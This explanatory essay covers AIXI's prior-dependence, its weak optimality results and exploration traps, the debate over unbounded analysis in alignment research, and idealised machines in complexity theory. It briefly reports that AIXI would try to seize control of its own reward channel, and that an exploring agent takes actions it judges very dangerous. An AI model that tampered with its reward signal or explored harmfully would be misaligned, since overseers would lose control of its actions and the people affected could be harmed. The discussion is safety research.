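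While the agent follows π, the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. Their shares of the total weight stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent continues to follow π, its value is the same under both parts. If it departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon$$

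AIXI therefore follows π whenever π's value is greater than ε. With ε = 0.1, ν has about 91% of the weight and ξ about 9%. If π has a value of 0.3, AIXI will follow it, because departing from it has a value of at most 0.091. In the real environment, another action might give a reward of 1 in every cycle, but AIXI never tries it and so never learns that departing from π goes unpunished.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version in which every environment is paired with a second one. The second environment behaves identically while the agent follows the policy π but penalizes any departure from it, and the prior gives this environment much more weight than the original.

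Leike and Hutter apply the result to predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If AIXI has a long horizon and the dogmatic prior for a policy π that gets only every third bit right, it follows π and earns an average of 1/3 per guess, while random guessing would earn 1/2. With a horizon of one cycle, AIXI predicts well, because it counts only the next reward, and a permanent punishment reduces that reward no more than a single wrong guess does.

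A prior can also make every policy optimal for AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct such a prior for an agent that counts rewards only up to cycle m, using a machine whose programs begin with m random bits. With two possible actions, each bit determines whether the machine swaps them in the corresponding cycle. The percepts up to cycle m then have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same expected reward.

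Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translations between the chosen machine and a standard reference machine. The dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. With ε = 0.1, it can run the reference machine's programs using only 4 extra bits. The translation in the other direction has to include the policy π, but "do nothing" is a very short policy. The proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use.

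AIXI-tl has the same problem because it only accepts candidate programs that provably don't overstate their expected reward under the same prior. If that prior is dogmatic, a program that departs from the policy π can only claim a low expected reward.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

The Legg-Hutter measure gives AIXI the highest score only if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that, with an unsuitable machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. They also lower AIXI's score by changing the measure instead of the agent. For example, the measure could give 99% of its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.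 A similar choice of machine can bring any computable policy, including "do nothing", arbitrarily close to the top score.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This result doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy, because Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

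No policy dominates another. If two policies π and ρ differ, they choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. Policy ρ does worse than π in that environment, so it doesn't dominate π. The environment is always computable, even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

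Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to that choice. This also changes the meaning of AIXI-tl's theorem, because its claims are about value under one particular prior.

### Why experience does not always correct a bad prior

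An agent might never learn enough to overcome its prior, because it sees only the consequences of its own actions. Solomonoff's predictor eventually overcomes any prior because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted.

Hutter illustrates the difference with an environment in which only one of many actions is correct and the rest earn nothing. If the correct action is an arbitrary 20-bit password, there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and any fixed search order can fail 1,048,575 times before it succeeds. Describing the environment takes only about 20 bits plus a constant. The best general bound on an agent's errors therefore grows exponentially with the environment's complexity, whereas Solomonoff's bound grows in proportion to it.

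An agent can eventually find the password, but it cannot recover from entering a trap, a part of the environment with low rewards and no exit. Hutter's pair of environments in which the first action fixes all later rewards contains such traps, and letting the agent delay its choice would not help. Suppose both environments give a reward of 0.5 per cycle until the agent presses a button, after which one gives 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever. The agent cannot tell them apart before pressing. If it never presses, it misses half the available reward in the first environment, and if it presses, it gets no further reward in the second. No agent can therefore guarantee that its average reward will approach that of the best policy in both environments.

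A weaker standard judges each decision by what was still achievable at the time. Hutter considered this fairer because an agent should not be blamed too much for one uninformed mistake. He claimed in 2003 that AIXI would meet a standard of this kind in every relevant environment, but Laurent Orseau later showed that it fails in some computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true.

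Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that explores enough for its average shortfall to approach zero, whichever universal machine it uses. This exploration includes actions that the agent already considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard also doesn't penalise the agent for entering a trap, because its behaviour counts as optimal once nothing better is achievable.

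Stronger guarantees hold when every mistake is recoverable. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state. An agent that considers only such environments and looks ever further ahead will perform optimally in the long run if it maximises expected reward under its prior. This guarantee doesn't extend to AIXI, which considers every computable environment, including those with traps from which it can't recover.

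Another approach is to get help with dangerous decisions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor. Over T steps, mentors lead exploration for at most a constant multiple of T^(2/3) log T steps, and the agent defers to them for safety on at most a fixed number of additional steps, so their share of the decisions approaches zero as T grows. The agent avoids blind exploration, but this requires access to someone who already knows how to act, which AIXI lacks.

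### Simplicity relative to what a learner knows

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, respond to the problem of choosing a machine by replacing absolute simplicity with how easily a learner could obtain a prediction method, given the information it already has. They call this information the learner's vantage point. For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but someone with a copy on the shelf can find it from the title alone.

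Formally, the universal machine gets an extra tape, q, that holds everything the learner can look up, such as a snapshot of the web. The new prior M^q(x) is the probability that the machine outputs data beginning with x when it runs a random program with access to q. If the learner has access to another programming language that suits the problem better, then q contains an interpreter for it, and a short program can use that interpreter.

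They measure a predictor's error by its log loss, L, which is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the data that actually occurred. In base 2, a predictor that gave the data a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Regret is the amount by which one predictor's loss exceeds another's. For any rival predictor μ_p, programmed by p, and any data x, they prove that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+\text{constant}$$

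Here M^(p,q) is the prior of a learner that can look up p as well as q. The logarithm on the right measures how much information p contains about the data beyond what q contains. If p contains 10 extra bits, then, ignoring the constant, the rival assigned the data at most 1,024 times the probability that M^q did, however long the sequence is. A rival can do much better than M^q only if it contains a lot of information about the data that q lacks, such as next year's sports results when those are what it has to predict.

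A further theorem limits how much such information a rival can get. If a program of r bits uses q and random coin tosses to generate p, then p contains, on average, at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant. A short program therefore cannot produce a much better predictor from q and coin tosses alone. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that M^q may predict badly, but that no predictor within the learner's reach will do substantially better.

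This is a better answer than declaring one universal machine natural, because it explains why a learner should use one starting point rather than another. It does not remove a difficulty that Sterkenburg raises. If the only real prediction methods are the computable ones, then a universal mixture of them is not a real method, because it is incomputable. Similarly, the learners whose methods M^q outperforms cannot compute M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and present M^q as an ideal for unlimited computation.

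The bound also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by spreading its probability across outcomes, whereas an agent has to commit to an action. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the bound fails when the learner must guess each bit outright. They construct a sequence on which M^q guesses every bit wrong, although at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They suggest that a broader bound may exist, but leave it to future work.

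An agent using the dogmatic prior ξ′ predicts the results of its own actions almost as well as one using ξ, but it may still follow a worthless policy forever. Because ξ′ contains ξ with a weight of ε/2, its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂(2/ε), however many predictions it makes. With ε = 0.1, that is about 4.3 bits.

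## Why do alignment researchers study agents with unlimited computing power?

Some alignment researchers study agents like AIXI because they think that if nobody can solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody understands it yet. They do so even though nobody will ever run AIXI and the proofs of its optimality guarantee less than they seem to.

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Unbounded analysis*, another of his Arbital articles. Unbounded analysis means working out how a program would behave if it ran on a computer too large to physically exist, or even on a machine more powerful than any computer. A program that would solve a problem on such a machine is an unbounded solution, and one that solves it on a real computer is a bounded solution. His main example is chess.

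### Chess before and after Shannon

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued correctly that someone must be hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess at all. He reasoned that a machine can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent can reply in many ways. Poe considered this a mathematical proof.

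In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every possible line of play to its end, then works backwards from the wins, draws and losses. It assumes that it will choose the best move for itself on its own turns, and that its opponent will choose the worst for it. Shannon's search is finite because 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move end the game in a draw. AIXI works back from its horizon in a similar way, but averages over percepts instead of assuming the worst. Poe was right that no single move follows from the position, but a machine that can examine all the moves can still choose one.

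No real computer could finish this search. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten. So Shannon also suggested looking only a few moves ahead and judging the resulting positions by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One of those ideas was alpha-beta pruning, which skips replies that cannot affect the choice of move. If one move guarantees a draw and another allows a reply that wins for the opponent, the program can reject the second move without examining any other replies to it.

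Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the program has to do, though someone who can may still be decades away from a solution that works with limited computing power. He thinks Poe would have learned more from Shannon's outline than from Deep Blue's code.

This kind of confusion can be hard to notice. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who says that an ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest "goodness", and who writes an impressive paper that represents goodness by a Greek letter. A programmer could write code to display the board and accept moves, but would get stuck on the function that calculates goodness. With practice, people can find such gaps at a whiteboard by trying to write a program for an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power.

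Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the same test to AI alignment in 2015. He asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. If something outside the agent supplied a score for diamonds, an agent like AIXI could maximise it without knowing how its hypotheses work internally. Without a score, the program would have to identify, within each hypothesis, the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It would also have to keep identifying them after it replaced its model of atoms with one of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to do this on a computer of any size, and MIRI chose to work on problems of this kind.

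Yudkowsky adds that an exact specification makes disagreements easier to settle. When people pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant a different design.

### Does the unbounded solution come first?

A program that solves a problem on a laptop would also solve it on an unlimited computer, so every bounded solution is also an unbounded one. But nobody has to understand the problem beforehand, because engineers can arrive at a working program by trial and error without knowing why it works.

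Theory has sometimes come before engineering and sometimes after it. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed the theory of computation before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, and Yudkowsky thinks their work is the most obvious reason Shannon succeeded where Poe failed. But Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer about a century before Turing, mainly for practical uses.

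Soares and a commenter on his post disagreed about a more recent case, the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Soares said that such improvised methods gave way once Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. The commenter replied that these models took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that expert systems lasted for decades elsewhere, until neural networks began to replace them.

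Neural networks are the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that theory helps practice. In the same post, Soares said researchers already knew how to solve computer vision and language processing by brute force, using a bounded version of AIXI. The systems that now do these tasks well are trained neural networks, which nobody built by scaling down that brute-force program. A member of AIXI Labs, a safety research group that studies Hutter's theory, accepts that engineers usually produce new capabilities before theorists explain them.

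Soares also reports that DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Legg's thesis among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. This suggests that an unbounded solution can persuade people to begin such work. It is weaker evidence that the theory helped them find a practical method, because Soares notes that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI.

MIRI's case is mainly about safety, so it depends less on this history than it may seem. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) already expected the easiest route to general AI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but thought a system designed for safety from the start would look very different. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* claims that designing an aligned system requires theory that designing a misaligned one does not. If that is true, the success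 of neural networks shows only that engineers can build capable systems without such theory.

Soares gives an example of why testing might not be enough. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to create an oscillating circuit. One of its designs used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio signals. Studying idealised agents carries a similar risk, because a mathematical model leaves out whatever its author thinks is irrelevant.

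### How an unbounded solution can mislead

One of several warnings about the method in *Unbounded analysis* is that researchers can assume away the difficulty they meant to study. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to build a successor that shares its goals. With enough computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly, work out everything the successor would do, and approve it if the consequences were good. But the agent has to be larger than the successor to run this simulation, so it could never approve a successor more powerful than itself, which is the case that matters most.

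Yudkowsky proposes stating what the solution left out and making it a new requirement. In this case, the agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions, just as a person can expect a strong chess program to win without predicting its moves.

Researchers then imagined an agent with unlimited time to search for proofs about its successor. This agent is just as impossible to run, but Yudkowsky considers it a better model because nobody knew how to make it work. The agent has to prove that it can trust a system that itself relies on proofs, and Kurt Gödel had shown limits to what a formal system can prove about itself. But the difficulty might come from using formal logic, and agents that reason with probabilities might not face it.

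A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, thought this likely. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) largely agreed, noting that people manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time, but he still wanted a theory of how such reasoning works.

Researchers can also hide the difficulty in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can alter it, whereas a real agent could take a drug or drop an anvil on its own head. One might try to repair the theory by adding a term to the agent's value:

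$$\text{value} = \text{expected reward} + R$$

where R is the expected value of every effect that changes or destroys the agent. The formula looks complete, but without a method for calculating R it is no more use than the philosopher's Greek letter. Yudkowsky treats it as a warning sign when a paper on a confusing problem is very easy to write.

The most familiar drawback is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes are more likely to survive. For example, Hutter made a mistaken claim about AIXI's optimality, and Orseau had to refute it on paper because no experiment could. Reviewers can also catch some mistakes by checking proofs. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found gaps in the main proof of a MIRI paper, and MIRI published clarifications. But checking a proof only establishes that a conclusion follows from the model, not that the model resembles a real system.

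Models with unlimited computing power are unrealistic in other ways too. AIXI's environment waits while the agent thinks, and a Cartesian boundary protects the agent from interference. A result about AIXI may depend on either assumption, and giving a real system more computing power would not make either one true.

### Limits of bounded algorithms

Participants on a web forum disagreed about how powerful an imaginary computer can reasonably be. One objected to assuming a hypercomputer, an imagined machine that can do things no ordinary computer can, such as deciding whether any given program halts. The critic compared this to assuming a contradiction, from which one can prove anything, and expected this kind of research to produce mostly paradoxes. The critic wanted to start with finite resources and let them grow only at the end of the analysis, a precaution that the physicist E. T. Jaynes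 recommended in probability theory.

A researcher defending the method replied that an unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded ones, meaning that ordinary programs should be able to approximate it as closely as one likes, given enough computing power. The operations the researcher accepted included Solomonoff induction, optimising any function, and finding a proof if one exists. Another participant pointed out that a physically impossible machine need not be contradictory. Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem does not rule out an oracle that solves it, because an oracle is not a program.

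Solomonoff's normalised predictions pass this test, but AIXI fails it because of exact ties. Suppose two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5, and a program calculates better and better estimates of each. Action A may be slightly ahead at one stage and action B at the next, so the program's choice can switch forever. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can keep its current choice unless another action's estimate is clearly higher, so it will eventually stop switching.

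So a slightly relaxed AIXI is a limit of bounded algorithms, but this is a weak condition. Standard methods for calculating π show how large the remaining error could be at each stage, but a program that approximates AIXI's values can't calculate this because of the halting problem.

An unbounded agent can also have strengths that every bounded version lacks. An environment that runs a copy of AIXI-tl can defeat it, whatever its time and length bounds, but no computable environment can run a copy of AIXI. A proof that AIXI is safe from some kind of manipulation could therefore fail for every agent that approximates it.

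An Open Philanthropy reviewer had a similar worry about a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method was guaranteed to follow some patterns eventually, but until then it could be certain of something it had not proved. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, rather than what it does in the limit. Soares answered that MIRI was trying to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, starting with ideals such as Solomonoff induction and "working inwards". When another reviewer objected that such algorithms take exponential time, Soares replied that the existing ideals were uncomputable, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress.

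### Programmes that start from AIXI

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It starts from AIXI, which she considers a simplistic model of ideal agency, and tries to fix AIXI's faults. Petillo writes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that without this kind of precision, debates about whether a machine has goals or understanding become clashes of intuition.

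Kosoy lists limited computing power as the first problem to solve. Restricting AIXI's hypotheses, as the truncated-hypothesis agent does, typically still leaves it far too slow. Efficient methods exist for environments with few possible states, but realistic environments have far too many. Twenty objects with ten possible conditions each give 10²⁰ combinations. She is looking for a language that builds complex hypotheses out of simple parts, so that an agent can describe a rich world and still plan quickly. She thinks it plausible that deep learning already does something like this.

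An agent with limited computing power also cannot consider hypotheses as complicated as the real world, so all its hypotheses will be wrong. Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can give a range of probabilities and the agent prepares for the worst case within that range. For example, if action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and action B gives a reward of 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent values B at 0.3 and chooses A. Allowing ranges lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

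In her master's thesis, Kosoy applied the approach to a version of the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. She analysed how much reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, and says the result mainly strengthens confidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable. The agenda also covers goals about things the agent doesn't observe directly, such as how many people have malaria. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but said most of the work remained and it was hard to tell whether the solution would come in time.

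AIXI Labs, a London non-profit that announced its launch in July 2026, stays closer to the original theory. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. The group plans to analyse risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then adapt the most promising ideas to agents based on language models and test them there. It also hopes to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic. It says it will not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI.

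AIXI Labs defends AIXI mainly as a way to study mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI Labs argues that this assumption leaves out the central problem of alignment, which is how to teach an agent to act competently for people without letting it corrupt the teaching. The agent has to avoid traps it has never entered by generalising from other experience. A prior over all computable environments gives a precise way to study how it could do this.

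AIXI Labs would prefer to study efficient algorithms with proofs of correctness, but thinks that requiring worst-case efficiency is too strict. AI has succeeded by learning shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case, and a theory restricted to provably efficient algorithms would practically have to replace deep learning.

Wyeth provisionally holds that AIXI is the simplest model that still contains the problems of aligning a superintelligence, a view AIXI Labs calls modest. Irreversible mistakes already occur in a simpler setting, Hutter's two environments with a decisive first action, so the need for AIXI has to come from generalisation. It is also uncertain whether AIXI is rich enough, because AIXI Labs lists how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve as an open question.

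### Objections to starting from the ideal

Some critics think that assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers to ask the wrong questions. Soares replied to one such critic that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because nobody has to use it. But the assumption can affect which solutions people look for. For example, a computer game can present an enormous world by calculating only what the player can see, and someone with an unlimited computer would have no reason to think of that technique.

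Another commenter on the MIRI post applied this objection to the diamond problem. AIXI can replace a rough model of the world with an exact one, which is why researchers ask what happens to the concept of carbon when the exact model has no carbon atoms in it. An agent with limited resources never has a single true model. It switches between rough and detailed models as needed, so it must learn how they correspond to be useful at all. The commenter expected ordinary AI research to solve that problem. This is a serious challenge to the chess argument, because if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, the fault may lie in how the problem was idealised.

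One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had another reason for doubt. The reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helps, so that problems with formal proof would hardly affect them. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates something that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either. That is reasonable if the heuristic does approximate the ideal in question, but the reviewer doubted that it would.

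Another reviewer named double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each available action and assumes the agent will take the one with the highest estimate, which is often too high by chance. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using separate estimates to choose the action and to judge its value. AIXI-tl also has to deal with inflated estimates, but it does so through an impossibly long search for proofs, whereas engineers can use double Q-learning today. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought other researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

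The track record also counts against the method. An Open Philanthropy staff member who examined MIRI's theoretical work at length found no case of a complete formal description of an AI system helping anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. The main examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had said that AIXI inspired their work. The staff member gave this research about a 10% chance of being very helpful, and thought it more promising to train systems to reason as people do.

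Defenders of the method don't expect to transfer whole designs. In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that to give an AI an off switch, researchers first have to recognise it as an open problem, then solve it for unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that works with real machine learning. He expected only the simple core of the solution to carry over to that version.

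One MIRI researcher suggested designing a safe agent around Solomonoff induction and then asking whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. The dogmatic prior predicts well but can lock AIXI into a worthless policy, so a safety argument would have to require much more of a replacement than good prediction.

A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement rejected AIXI because it solves a different problem from the one developers face. AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want. Developers currently combine training on large amounts of human data with short tasks whose results are fairly easy to judge, and the commenter thinks this works because it makes the signal clearer. The commenter considers an assistance game, in which an agent tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer, a better model. The commenter would find AIXI more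 relevant if someone could describe a series of agents that get steadily better at such games until one starts to ignore the signal, as AIXI does.

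## Does complexity theory's use of idealised machines support the method?

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, relies on several idealised machines that nobody can build. This precedent is one defence of studying AIXI, but it supports the method only in part. Complexity theorists mostly use these machines to learn what real computers cannot do, or what they can check, whereas alignment researchers often want to know what a powerful agent will do.

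### The endless tape

Every real computer has limited memory, while a Turing machine never runs out of tape. The Turing machine still describes a programmer's situation better than the literally correct finite model does. A computer with 8 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of possible states, so a program that runs for more steps than that must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, one could therefore solve the halting problem for this computer by waiting. But the number of states has about 20 billion digits, so nobody can wait that long.

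Turing's result also transfers to real computers. A Turing machine can do everything a laptop can, so if no Turing machine can correctly classify every program as halting or not, no laptop can either. Engineers therefore build program checkers that sometimes miss an error or raise a false alarm. In general, whatever is impossible for a stronger machine is impossible for a weaker one. Algorithms don't transfer this way, because a weaker machine may be unable to run them.

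A Turing machine's unlimited tape is a mild idealisation. Any computation that finishes has used a finite amount of tape, so a large enough computer could repeat it. AIXI-tl needs only this idealisation, although it requires more computation than any physical computer could perform. AIXI needs an oracle, which is a much stronger assumption.

### Machines that guess

A nondeterministic machine can split at any step into copies that try different options, and it outputs "yes" if any copy succeeds. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches and a list of rules about which may be on together. The machine tries all 2¹⁰⁰ settings at once, so it takes only as long as checking one. A laptop that checked a billion settings per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

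The nondeterministic machine is useful in complexity theory because an ordinary computer can check its solutions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial time, and it contains exactly the problems for which an ordinary computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In the 1970s, Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp showed that many practical problems, including scheduling and route planning, are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. An engineer who recognises such a problem usually looks for an approximation instead of an exact method that is always fast.

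This advice assumes that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. The stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that one NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of this hypothesis that AI systems produced in 2026, so even standard assumptions about hardness are open to challenge.

Complexity theorists use the nondeterministic machine to classify problems that are already precisely defined, not as an ideal to approximate. Hutter instead offers AIXI as a definition for problems that lack one. He points out that unlimited computation would make it trivial to play perfect chess or solve NP-complete problems, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has properly defined those problems. A definition can be wrong because it describes a different problem from the one people care about, and complexity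 theory has no test for that.

### One question, two oracles

Turing's proof still works if every machine in it has the same oracle. For example, a machine with a halting oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines with that oracle. Complexity theorists say that a proof relativises if it remains valid whatever oracle the machines share. Its conclusion transfers easily to real computers, because it also holds for a useless oracle that always answers 0.

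Other conclusions depend on the oracle. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975), Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay built one oracle under which P equals NP and another under which it does not.

The oracle that makes P and NP equal can answer any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. That much memory is enough to try a nondeterministic machine's guesses one at a time and to work out the oracle's answers along the way. An ordinary machine can therefore give the oracle the whole problem and get the result in one step.

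The oracle that separates P from NP holds a secret list of strings and answers whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. A nondeterministic machine can guess a string and query it. An ordinary machine has to search, and with n = 100, even 10,000 queries cover almost none of the 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed the list so that every ordinary polynomial-time program gives a wrong answer for at least one length. For each program, they chose a new length and ran the program, answering "not on the list" to every query about a string of that length. If the program's output was that the list had no such string, they added one it had not queried. If its output was that there was one, they added nothing.

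P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others, so no proof that relativises, meaning one that still holds whatever oracle is added, can settle whether P equals NP for real computers. This result concerns only P and NP, but it is a good reason for caution about agents that need oracles. If a researcher gives an agent a halting oracle, or one of the reflective oracles that let idealised agents reason about each other, the conclusion may depend on that choice. A conclusion that held under many oracles, or without one, would be stronger evidence about bounded agents.

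### Optimal up to a constant

An algorithm can also be optimal in theory and useless in practice, even on an ordinary computer. Levin's universal search, from 1973, applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks every output until one is correct. If some program p solves the problem, the search takes at most

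$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot \text{time}^+_p(x)$$

steps on the input x, where time⁺ is the time p takes, including the check. The multiplier stays the same however large x is, so in O(·) notation Levin's search is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered that program. But if the best program is 100 bits long, the multiplier is about 10³⁰. A problem that the program solves in a microsecond would take the search up to 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

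Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplier to 5. His algorithm divides its time among three tasks:

- It spends 10% on listing proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit.
- It spends 10% on calculating what those limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends 80% on running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then from the start again for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on.

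The 5 comes from the third task. If the best program needs t steps, the first run that is long enough for it lasts at most 2t steps, and all the runs up to that point take less than 4t. These runs get 80% of the time, so the total is at most 4t/0.8 = 5t. The algorithm also has to find the program, which adds two more terms:

$$\text{time}(x)\;\le\; 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

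Here t_p(x) is the provable limit on p's running time, and time with the subscript t_p is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants are

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)},\qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\text{proof})^2\big)$$

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, and a known faster method takes about n^2.81 times a constant. If an undiscovered method provably takes only about n² log n, Hutter's algorithm is already within a factor of 5 of its speed for large enough matrices.

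The matrices would have to be extremely large. If the proof is only 200 bits long, the optimistic figure used earlier for AIXI-tl, then c_p is about 5 × 10⁶⁶ steps, ignoring the constant inside the O(·). That is far beyond Lloyd's estimate for all the world's computers. If the program is 100 bits long and its time limit takes 20 bits to describe, d_p is about 5 × 10³⁷. For any input a person could write down, the search for the proof takes practically all the running time, and the factor of 5 is irrelevant.

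These constants are easy to overlook. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) summarises Hutter's result as a running time of O(t_p), apart from a factor of 5, and omits c_p. Hutter himself calls his bounds on the constants tremendous, and suggests reading his paper as a warning about a notation in which 10⁴² counts as O(1). He also notes that other researchers have applied Levin's search successfully, and hopes the same will be possible with his own method.

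Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, tried to reduce the constants directly. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the change is useful. It also tests short programs that write proofs, which can find a long but regular proof much faster than Hutter's method of trying every proof in order of length. But the machine must find its first improvement with its original search, and it can only use improvements it can prove useful.

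AIXI-tl's optimality result is of the same kind as Hutter's and Levin's. Each proves that one method can match every other method of a certain type in the limit. This is surprising and worth knowing, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two programs for a real computer.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Hardness results can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a useful algorithm look hopeless. The standard example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947 for linear programming. A typical problem is to find how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most profit from limited supplies of labour and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and if a best plan exists, one lies at a corner. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the profit until no neighbour is better.

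In *How Good Is the Simplex Algorithm?* (1972), Victor Klee and George Minty built problems on which Dantzig's version of the algorithm visits every corner of a distorted cube. With 50 variables, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, corners. On problems from industry, the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. Leonid Khachiyan published a method in 1979 that takes polynomial time even in the worst case, but in practice it was much slower than simplex.

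Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2004). They showed that when a problem's numbers contain small random errors, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average, whatever the original numbers were. The very slow cases depend on exact values that measured data will almost never have.

The history of the simplex method supports AIXI Labs' objection to requiring worst-case efficiency. In 1972, anyone who insisted on a worst-case guarantee would have rejected the simplex method, even though it was the best algorithm available for linear programming.

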